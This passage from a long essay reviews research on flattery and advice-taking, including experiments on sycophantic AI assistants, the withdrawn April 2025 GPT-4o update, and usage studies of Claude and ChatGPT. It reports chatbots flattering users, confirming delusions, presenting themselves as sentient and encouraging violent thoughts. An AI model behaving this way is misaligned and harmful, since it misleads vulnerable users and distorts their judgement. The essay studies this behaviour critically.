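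The people who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. They were also more confident in their first guesses, which were no more accurate than anyone else's. Their confidence explained part of the difference in the weight they gave the advice.

Ignoring bad advice does no harm. In the fourth study, 126 students estimated tuition fees again, but this time each saw the honest guesses of a randomly chosen student. Those made to feel powerful gave the advice less weight than the others did (0.19 versus 0.25), and their final estimates were less accurate, off by an average of $10,015 versus $8,748.

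See and colleagues describe the powerful students as less accurate, but that difference misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.086). The evidence was stronger in a second comparison, where averaging every guess with the adviser's would have brought the powerful students $1,542 closer to the truth and the others only $498 closer (p = 0.013). But the 0.06 difference in the weight the two groups gave advice seems too small to produce that result. On a rough straight-line calculation, it explains about $300 of the $1,044 gap, and chance differences in the students' first guesses may account for some of the rest.

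### Much larger effects, and a reason for caution

*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reported much stronger results from nearly the same writing exercise. In the first experiment, 107 students guessed the weights of people in photographs and earned a dollar for each final guess within ten pounds. The advice they received was within 5% of the true weight. Students who had written about having power ignored the advice completely in 65.6% of their judgements, compared with 25.7% for those who had written about lacking power and 34.2% for those who had written about shopping.

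Powerful people gave expert advice no more weight than other advice. In an experiment with 199 students, some learned that their adviser had been among the best 5% in an earlier session. The powerful group ignored these experts 56.0% of the time, and the powerless group ignored them 6.7% of the time. Tost and colleagues attribute this to rivalry, because powerful people felt more competitive when their adviser was an expert and became more confident as a result.

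Their last experiment suggested that expecting to cooperate with an adviser could be a remedy. All 202 participants wrote about having power, and then expected either to compete or to cooperate with their adviser in a later task. Those who expected to compete ignored the experts in 38.7% of judgements, compared with 15.1% for those who expected to cooperate. The paper does not report how accurate the final estimates were.

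There are strong reasons not to rely on these results, although they would explain a good deal about Saddam Hussein correcting his generals if they were sound. The effects are much larger than those that See and colleagues found. Both teams ran an experiment with jars of coins. In Tost and colleagues' version, powerless participants gave advice a weight of 0.63 and powerful participants gave it 0.14, a difference of 0.49. The difference in See and colleagues' version was 0.09. That is a large gap for such similar tasks, even though students in a laboratory who are paid for accuracy may behave differently from adults online.

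One member of the team, Francesca Gino, later lost her post at Harvard after accusations, which she denies, that she fabricated data in other papers. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and a judge ruled for the university on all eight claims in her lawsuit (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

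Journals have retracted four of Gino's papers, and in November 2026 the blog Data Colada published a post, *Data Falsificada #5*, with what it calls evidence of fraud in a fifth. The paper on power is not among the five. However, her two co-authors on that paper told Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in her papers came from, that she was involved in collecting the data for all the paper's four experiments. Many Co-Authors does not check the answers it posts. None of this shows that the results on power are false, but until another team replicates them, See and colleagues' much smaller effect is the better guide.

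That effect needs repeating too. Both papers appeared before psychologists commonly preregistered their studies (publishing their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data). Experiments that try to change behaviour with a brief cue have since had a poor replication record. Independent teams made 52 attempts to repeat findings of this general kind, and none produced a significant effect in the original direction. In one experiment, feeling powerful improved people's golf, but larger repetitions found little or no effect.

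Writing about one's own power for several minutes is a stronger treatment than most such cues, and See and colleagues' participants said the memory made them feel powerful. But writing a short essay is a very mild imitation of ruling a country. Years of being obeyed might change a person far more, or rulers might learn from serious mistakes that no experiment with coins can reproduce.

### What this means for people without power

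If rank made rulers ignore advice, histories of rulers overstate the danger of flattery to ordinary people. The woman with the café plan commands nobody, so she might hear as much praise as a king and still be more willing to listen when someone mentions the two closures.

The effect is small, which limits this reassurance. In See and colleagues' last two studies, even people who had just written about being powerless moved only about a quarter of the way towards the advice, when halfway would usually have been better. Feeling powerful reduced that movement by another 6 to 9 percentage points. Most of the neglect of advice therefore occurred even without a feeling of power.

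See and colleagues think power does harm largely by making people too sure of their first answer. Praise might produce the same confidence. The flattered executives studied by Park and colleagues overrated their own ability, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers from an AI model made people more certain that they were right in a dispute. An AI model's flattery could therefore give users some of a ruler's certainty even if they have no power.

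None of the laboratory studies described here tested the whole sequence, from praise to confidence to ignoring advice. An experimenter could test it fairly easily by praising the first estimates of a randomly chosen half of the participants, then showing everyone the same advice. If the praised group gave the advice less weight, praise would have the same effect that See and colleagues attribute to power.

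Such a user's overconfidence would matter when the assistant, or anyone else, contradicts her. It wouldn't stop her from accepting an answer that agrees with her, since that doesn't require changing her mind. If an assistant praises her for ten messages and then raises a serious problem with the rent, the praise may have made the warning easier to dismiss.

In See and colleagues' last study, students became more confident after seeing someone else's estimates, whether or not the researchers had made them feel powerful. On average, their confidence rose from 3.47 to 3.88 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that the less powerful students felt surer because they had used the advice, and the more powerful ones because they had resisted it. Consulting an AI assistant could similarly raise a user's confidence, even if she didn't change her plan.

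### Onlookers and private praise

Rulers were usually flattered in front of other people. In experiments published in 2023, with a total of 4,612 participants, Benjamin Rogers, Ovul Sezer and Nadav Klein found that leaders who reward flatterers look naive to observers. Leaders who care about their reputation therefore have a reason to resist flattery, or at least to hide how much they enjoy it.

Together with Vonk's finding that onlookers think less of a flatterer than his target does, this suggests that a third person can help by noticing the flattery, and that the target, knowing this, is more careful. Neither happens when a user reads an assistant's praise alone, because her friends will see the café but not the fifty messages in which the assistant called it a wonderful idea.

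Courtiers often couldn't provide this check either. Zhao Gao punished the officials who contradicted him about the deer. A ruler therefore loses more than an ordinary man, whose friends can tease him for believing a salesman's compliments and risk only his bad temper.

Onlookers are biased too. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied how people react to seeing someone else receive a compliment that seems sincere. On reflection, onlookers may think well of the person who gives it, but they also spontaneously compare themselves with the person praised. If an AI assistant praises a user's plan to open a café, a friend who has always wanted to open one may be too quick to call the praise ridiculous.

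The woman can bring in an onlooker by showing a friend the conversation. The friend should read the assistant's actual words, because a summary would come from the person those words were meant to please. It would also help if the friend, like Galen's stranger, had nothing to gain or lose from the café.

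## Experiments with flattering AI assistants

Researchers can give some people an AI assistant and others none, then see who ends up closer to the truth. Historians can't make this comparison, because nobody can find out how Saddam Hussein would have judged the American advance without generals who flattered him. The comparison requires a no-AI control group and a way to know the truth, and few experiments on AI sycophancy have both. Without them, an alarming result may show only that people who talk to a flatterer end up with different opinions from people who talk to a critic.

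### How often assistants take the user's side

AI assistants approve of what their users do more readily than people would, but the best-known figure for the gap is confusing. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in its final version in the journal Science in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This would normally mean that the models approved about 58 times for every 39 times that people did, but the real gap is much bigger.

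The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit. According to the tables in the 2025 preprint, the human answers endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time. The models did so between 77% and 94% of the time. Their average was about 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher than the human rate and more than twice as high. The Decoder's news report, *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, also gives the gap in percentage points. Its figure of 49 appears to be the average of this 48 and two similar numbers, 51 and 47, from other sets of messages.

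Neither number is really a comparison with people. The 51% comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, which fixed the human approval rate at zero. The 47% is the models' approval rate for 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the researchers had no human answers to compare it with.

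The 48-point gap also depends on which answers are included. Cheng and colleagues included only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, and most answers, from both people and models, did neither. Across all answers, the average model clearly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time, compared with 12% for people, and two of the 11 models were close to the human level. By either measure, the average model endorsed users' actions roughly twice as often as people did.

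One of the forum posts came from a visitor to a park without bins, who had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable". Approval rates on these posts ranged from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for the Chinese model Qwen, according to The Decoder. But a model that excuses the visitor may be lenient with everyone, rather than siding with whoever is asking. To tell the difference, the researchers would also have had to describe the same quarrels from the other person's side. The tests ran between March and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

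### Flatterers compared with critics

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test whether approval from an AI assistant influences people. In two of them, people imagined being in a family dispute. In one story, a man tells his relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit users had judged him in the wrong. Each participant read an answer that either approved of the behaviour or criticised it. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

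People who received approval were surer that they were in the right than people who received criticism. On a seven-point scale, the difference was about two points in one of the imagined-dispute experiments, 1.5 points in the other, and one point after people discussed their own conflicts. Those who received approval were also less willing to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour, though the difference was only half a point for real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

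These judgements did not depend on whether the answer sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it, although they trusted the AI less. Fogg and Nass had likewise found that people responded to a computer's praise even when they knew it was empty.

However, the live chats compared the flattering assistant with a harsh one. The researchers told the flattering assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". An honest friend would hear the story before doing either. Suppose a woman would have rated herself five out of seven without talking to anyone. If she would still rate herself five after talking to the flattering assistant, but four after talking to the critical one, the experiment would show a one-point effect even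 though the flattery had changed nothing.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval. To check that the flattering assistant was realistic, they gave ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations. Both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the flattering assistant did. The critical assistant had no similar match among ordinary assistants.

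It is also unclear which group was closer to the truth. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, and an assistant that blames everyone will persuade some blameless people to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because the flattered participants in those moved away from a verdict other people had reached.

The flattering assistant's omissions may explain much of its effect. Fewer than one in ten of its answers in the live chats mentioned how the other person might see things, while the critical assistant's answers did so much more often. Leaving out a sibling's feelings, for example, is a way of withholding bad news, even when everything the assistant writes about the user is true.

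Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people and four language models. Participants first stated, for example, how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Short conversations with flattering chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People thought the disagreeable chatbots were highly biased and the flattering ones were not.

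A more extreme opinion about guns isn't necessarily less accurate. But participants who had talked to a flattering chatbot also rated themselves further above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. A chat about gun control provides hardly any evidence of someone's empathy, so this looks like the kind of inflated confidence that Park and colleagues found among flattered executives.

Rathje and colleagues also found that one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. If this holds for business plans, the woman with the café plan is more likely to be misled by an answer that lists every reason to open and leaves out the two closures than by the word "brilliant".

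### Looking for a rule with a confirming assistant

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths used a puzzle with a definite answer to avoid ambiguity about what was true. They asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, each participant guessed the rule and rated how likely the guess was to be right. Between rounds, an assistant based on GPT-5.1 supplied another example.

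Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". If the assistant then offers 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, the participant feels confirmed without learning anything. An example such as 2-8-14 shows that the guess is too narrow.

The researchers told some assistants to confirm the participant's guess, some to contradict it, some to praise the participant, and some to take examples from a list of random even numbers. Others had no instructions about which examples to choose.

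| Assistant's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praise the participant | 11.8% | not reported |
| Confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the uninstructed assistant became more confident, although 94% of them had the wrong rule. Those who saw random numbers found the rule five times as often, and their confidence fell sharply. That fall was mostly an improvement, since people with the wrong rule are closer to the truth when they doubt it.

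Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why confirming examples are unhelpful. Suppose half of a large group guess rule A, half guess rule B, and an assistant keeps giving each person examples generated from that person's own guess. Everyone becomes more confident, but the group stays evenly split, whichever rule is true.

The uninstructed assistant's examples seem to have done more harm than compliments did, since the praising assistant's users found the rule at least as often as the uninstructed assistant's users. With about a hundred people in each group, the difference between 5.9% and 11.8% could easily be chance. Choosing 8-10-12 may not be flattery in the usual sense, because the model could have taken the participant's guess as a request for an example that fits it.

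This experiment had no control group without an assistant either. A random list of even numbers is unusually helpful for solving this puzzle, and people rarely get one in real life. When people choose their own examples, they tend to pick ones that fit their guess, as the psychologist Peter Wason found when he introduced the task in 1960. People whose guesses the assistant confirmed may therefore have done about as badly as they would have alone. The random-number group also had the most dropouts, with 16% never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses were confirmed.

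### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who decided alone. In March 2026, they recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. Participants estimated a tax bill, divided money between savings and shares, forecast a company's earnings, or said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Real money depended on 24 of the 30 decisions. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study by other economists, so they could not pick ones that suited their argument.

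In one task, the participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenters would double the amount sent, but there was a 10% chance that it would be lost. Each participant first said whether they were leaning towards sending a substantial amount or towards sending little or nothing. For about a third of the decisions, chosen at random, the participant then decided without talking to a chatbot. For the rest, they first spent about three minutes discussing the problem with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Half of these chatbots imitated an ordinary assistant. The researchers told the other half to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

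The ordinary version favored the user's side. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when the argument supported the user's leaning than when it opposed it. On average, about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and its tone was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

People who leaned towards generosity and people who leaned towards keeping the money moved closer together after talking to the ordinary assistant, whereas believing all this should have moved them further apart. Averaged across the tasks, people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart when they decided alone. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices typically vary in a task.) Talking to the assistant narrowed that gap by about 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and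 only the task about the price of coffee showed any sign of a wider one.

The more flattering version eliminated most of this convergence. About 77% of the arguments it raised favored the user's side, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change. Extra flattery therefore affects people's choices, but even this version did not push them measurably further apart than if they had decided alone.

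Few experts expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most of them correctly expected the assistant to be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that it would drive people further apart. They answered a question about sycophancy just before making this prediction, which may have made the danger seem larger. Even so, their answers suggest that specialists, like the essayists who compare assistants to courtiers, tend to assume that a flattering adviser must make its listener's judgement worse.

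People can converge on a mistake, so closer agreement doesn't show that their answers became more accurate. Seven of the tasks had a correct answer, and on those the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Despite being sycophantic, it left people slightly closer to the truth than they would have been without it. The other tasks had no correct answer, so nobody can say whether people's answers improved. A person who planned to give a stranger $2 and gave $1.50 after a chat may have thought more carefully, or may have drifted towards an amount that the assistant's replies suggested was normal.

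### Whether users see through the flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence by arguing that users discount an assistant's agreement, as does the ruler who knows how lenient his adviser is, but can still learn from the facts it mentions and the objections it raises. On this account, the more flattering version weakened the convergence because it was more agreeable than users had come to expect.

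Some of the evidence fits this account. People's choices converged more when the assistant stated more facts, raised a larger share of opposing arguments or, on questions with a right answer, mentioned a number close to it. Participants who used AI tools at least weekly also converged more, as expected if experience teaches people how much to discount. The researchers found no link between convergence and the length of the chat, so extra time to think doesn't seem to explain it. They also didn't find that praise made criticism easier to accept, which is some evidence against Castiglione's advice to sweeten hard lessons.

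These patterns are only correlations, and frequent users may differ from others in many ways, such as asking better questions. Nobody measured how much flattery the participants expected. A more direct test would be to tell half of the participants beforehand how strongly the chatbot favoured its users. If discounting is the explanation, the warning should protect those who receive it from the more flattering version.

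Cheng and colleagues' experiment on AI and human authorship could be consistent with people discounting an AI's approval, even though it did not find that an AI label reduced an answer's influence. The experiment measured the gap between approval and criticism. A habitual flatterer's praise deserves less weight than other people's, but its criticism deserves more, so discounting could leave that gap unchanged.

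The studies also appear to disagree about whether people want to be flattered. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and were 13% more inclined to use the flattering assistant again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later conversation, though that difference could be due to chance. Both results make sense if people like an assistant that mostly takes their side but find open cheerleading slightly excessive. If so, companies have a commercial reason to keep some sycophancy but no obvious reason to add more.

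That matches what Conlon and Schwardmann found when they sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading ones available in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary assistant, and all were less sycophantic than its flattering one. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. The comparison covers only each model's first reply, so it would miss an assistant that starts out balanced but gives way when the user insists.

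### Executives, ChatGPT and Nvidia's share price

In a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders described an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives. They showed participants the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and asked them to predict it a month ahead. Some participants then consulted ChatGPT while others talked to one another, and everyone could revise their forecast. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and they made worse forecasts than those who had talked to colleagues.

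The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's detailed, authoritative answers reassured people, while colleagues were sceptical and made one another more cautious. A manager who predicts a spectacular rise in front of colleagues also risks looking foolish, and a private chat lacks that restraint.

Flattery may have had little to do with the optimism. ChatGPT could have produced it by extending Nvidia's long rise into the future, without knowing what anyone hoped for. A single company's share price is also a poor test of judgement, because the optimists would have looked wise if the price had jumped. And since the main comparison was with talking to colleagues, some of the difference may come from colleagues helping rather than the assistant doing harm. Still, the woman with the café plan may get more from an hour with people who have run a business than from an hour with ChatGPT.

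### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments disappears once we ask what the researchers compared the assistant with.

| Experiment | Assistant | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to approve | Assistant told to disapprove | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
| Rathje and colleagues | Flattering | Disagreeable chatbot | More extreme and more certain |
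| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary | Random examples | Found the rule much less often |
| Harvard Business Review | Ordinary | Colleagues | More optimistic, less accurate |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No assistant | Opposite leanings closer, slightly more accurate |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to flatter more | No assistant | No clear change in the gap |

A flattering assistant can easily be worse than a critic, a good set of examples or a sensible colleague and still be better than nothing. A king with one flattering minister would have been better off with an honest one, but not necessarily with no minister at all.

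Researchers who want a strong effect also tend to instruct the assistant to flatter, and the instruction matters. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found that standard models did not change political attitudes, while chatbots instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. The number puzzle is the exception, because the ordinary assistant did about as badly there as the one told to confirm guesses. But in that game the assistant could only supply examples, and its job was to let the participant find the rule. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, it could state a fact or explain an objection, which seemed to help.

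The tasks participants did afterwards may also matter. People lose nothing by telling a researcher that they feel strongly about gun control. Most of the choices that Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made could cost them money, which gave them a reason to look past the compliments. Cheng and colleagues asked participants how willing they were to apologise, but did not record whether they later did.

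The most important difference for everyday users is probably between questions about the world and questions about themselves. A user who asks about tax gets information from the assistant's training that she may not have. When she asks whether she treated her sister badly, the assistant has only her side of the story. It can remind her that her sister may see things differently, but it can't supply the facts she left out.

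Conlon and Schwardmann found evidence against this explanation: no significant difference between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. But their moral questions covered topics such as gifts to strangers and public policy, and none asked participants to judge something they had already done to a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that flattery may have a stronger effect where people's identity is at stake.

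The café plan involves both kinds of question. An assistant could well improve her estimate of the rent or the loan repayments, even while flattering her. It is a much less reliable judge of whether she has a talent for business, because it knows about that only from her messages.

### Confidence, and the length of the experiments

In nearly all these experiments, people became more confident after talking to an assistant that agreed with them, and sometimes that confidence was justified. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became surer of their answers to questions with a correct answer, and their answers had improved. They also became surer of their decisions where there was no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether that confidence was justified. But they did not become significantly surer that their original leaning was right, although a simple account of flattery would predict that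 they would.

In the number puzzle, participants grew more confident even though nearly all of them were wrong. This resembles the inflated confidence that advice books warned of, but Plutarch's great man had honest friends whom he no longer believed, while these participants never saw an example that contradicted them. In their case, withholding bad news produced the overconfidence. The experiment ended there, so we don't know whether a participant who felt sure would have resisted a contrary example in a fourth round.

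The experiments were also very short compared with life at a court. The number puzzle took about five minutes, and Conlon and Schwardmann's chats about three minutes each. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies of 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. They found that flattering AI gave users emotional support and affirmation straight away, but that over time users found dealing with other people more effortful and less satisfying. That could be the start of the selection of advisers, in which a user keeps the assistant and gradually stops asking friends.

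No experiment covers years of use. Over that time, users may get better at discounting flattery, as the results for weekly users suggest. Alternatively, repeated small approvals may gradually change what users think of their own judgement, as praise from colleagues seems to have done to the executives studied by Park et al. A proper test would need a control group willing to live without AI assistants for just as long, and such people are becoming harder to find.

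## Flattering AI assistants in actual use

Records of how people actually use AI assistants cover far more people than a laboratory can, but they lack a control group.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company saw that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

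OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had combined several changes, including a new training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

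The update also passed OpenAI's review. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, which the release process did not test for. OpenAI released the update because of the positive test results and user reactions, despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

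The testers spoke up, so bad news wasn't withheld. The problem was that users' approval counted both in training the model and in deciding whether to release it. A trial that measures how much people like a model can't show whether it has learned to please them at the expense of the truth, just as a king's enjoyment of a courtier's company doesn't show whether the courtier is honest.

OpenAI has since promised to test models for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It had withdrawn the flattering version within five days and published accounts of the mistake, and few rulers in the histories did the same with a flatterer. OpenAI's accounts don't give the number of people who acted on the model's advice in the meantime.

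### The protest over GPT-4o's removal

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote on his blog that there was no transition period and the older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes saying that GPT-4o had helped its writer through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human".

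OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in within days, and by 12 August GPT-4o was again a standard option for all paying ChatGPT users. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

The philosophers Eisikovits and Turner, in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, attribute the protest to subscribers' attachment to the model's "warm, enthusiastically agreeable tone". If they are right, the users resembled a king who recalls a dismissed favourite because the new minister is less pleasant. They would be selecting their adviser for its manner, and the company would be supplying whichever one they preferred.

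The protest proves that some people badly wanted GPT-4o back, but not that they wanted flattery. In a later notice, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had asked for time to move creative work to another model, and that they liked GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. People can want warmth without wanting flattery, and losing a familiar tool overnight would annoy them even if the tool were rude. OpenAI had also withdrawn the April update more than three months earlier, so the protesters were not asking for that version. To measure demand for flattery alone, the company would have to offer two equally warm versions, one of which corrected people more often, and see which they kept.

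The size of the group is also uncertain. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers and most users couldn't have chosen it. A devoted minority would be consistent with the experiments in which participants, on average, had no preference for extra flattery. Such a minority can still affect everyone else, since OpenAI says that these users' feedback directly shaped the next two models, which came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

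### False beliefs in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what an AI assistant confirms in everyday use and whether a conversation with it could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

Severe cases of distorted belief, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). In 0.048% (about one in 2,100), the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it.

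Some of these users thought relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and took technical faults and coincidences as proof. Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Others believed they were prophets or gods. When the researchers included moderate cases, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Claude seldom invented facts. It much more often endorsed what the user already believed, or gave a precise answer to a question nobody could answer precisely.

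In most of these conversations, the distortion grew as the user asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. The simulation by Chandra and colleagues shows the same pattern. They also quote Altman to explain why a low rate matters: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". Similarly, Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day at Claude's rate, about 76,000 of them would be severe.

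Those figures are per conversation, not per person. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell how many people were involved. If every conversation carried the same risk, someone who had a thousand would face about a 53% chance of at least one severe case. But the cases probably cluster among a few users, which would make most people's risk much lower and some people's much higher.

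The average also combines topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. A company can therefore use ratings to detect advice that people regret, but not false beliefs that they still hold. Its models need not pick up this bias. When the researchers used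 one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of many answers, the share of harmful answers hardly changed.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who came to harm, many of them from a support group. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

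The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so their figures don't measure how common such cases are. They also had no logs from unharmed users for comparison. If chatbots flatter unharmed users just as often, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded.

### What ChatGPT users report

Many users notice the flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that 54,014 users wrote in the second half of 2025.

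About 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about flattery or related behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive ones. The researchers estimated these shares by counting emotional words, a method that handles sarcasm badly. The shares cover only discussions found by keyword search, not ChatGPT's users in general.

Some users had come up with Plutarch's tests on their own. One gave ChatGPT weak business ideas, and it approved them all. Others pretended to be a different person, reworded a question to see whether the answer reversed, or gave the same prompt to a rival assistant. Around 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions for reducing flattery. One user had learned to skip the compliments, a crude form of discounting.

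Another user learned how readily ChatGPT praised everything only after becoming convinced that a project would succeed, then lost all motivation and gave the project up. The project may have been hopeless, or it may have been decent work whose owner no longer trusted any praise of it. Histories of courts contain little about people abandoning good work for this second reason.

Users who welcomed the agreement often described trauma, isolation or low self-esteem, and some said it had saved their lives. Some of that agreement may not have been sycophantic. For example, an assistant is correct to agree with a woman who says that her partner's violence isn't her fault.

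Users who believe the flattery matter most to the comparison with kings, but they can't be identified from the forum because only users who notice flattery would think to complain about it.

### Recent measurements

Anthropic published its most recent detailed figures on 30 April 2026. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when the user had pushed back against Claude's answer, compared with 9% otherwise.

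Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations in which users pushed back about their relationships. It tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved on other topics too. The test is deliberately hard, so it doesn't show how often the models are sycophantic in normal use, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. Anthropic also used its own model to grade its own product.

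Outside testers Conlon and Schwardmann covered more companies, comparing 102 models, some as recent as September 2026, and found no significant improvement since 2024. Both their result and Anthropic's can be true, because one company can improve on relationship advice while the average model stays the same. Their comparison also covered only first replies, while Anthropic graded whether Claude held its position under pressure.

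Measured rates of sycophancy in real use range from less than 1% to more than 80%, mostly because the researchers counted different things in different places.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential for false belief | 1.5 million Claude conversations | 0.076% |
| Anthropic | Sycophantic behaviour | About 38,000 requests for personal guidance | 9% |
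| Moore and colleagues | Markers of sycophancy | Chatbot messages to 19 people who reported harm | Over 80% |

### What the person would otherwise have heard

None of these records can show that an assistant caused a belief. A man who asks Claude whether his colleagues are spying on him already suspects it, and without Claude he might have grown just as certain or dropped the idea.

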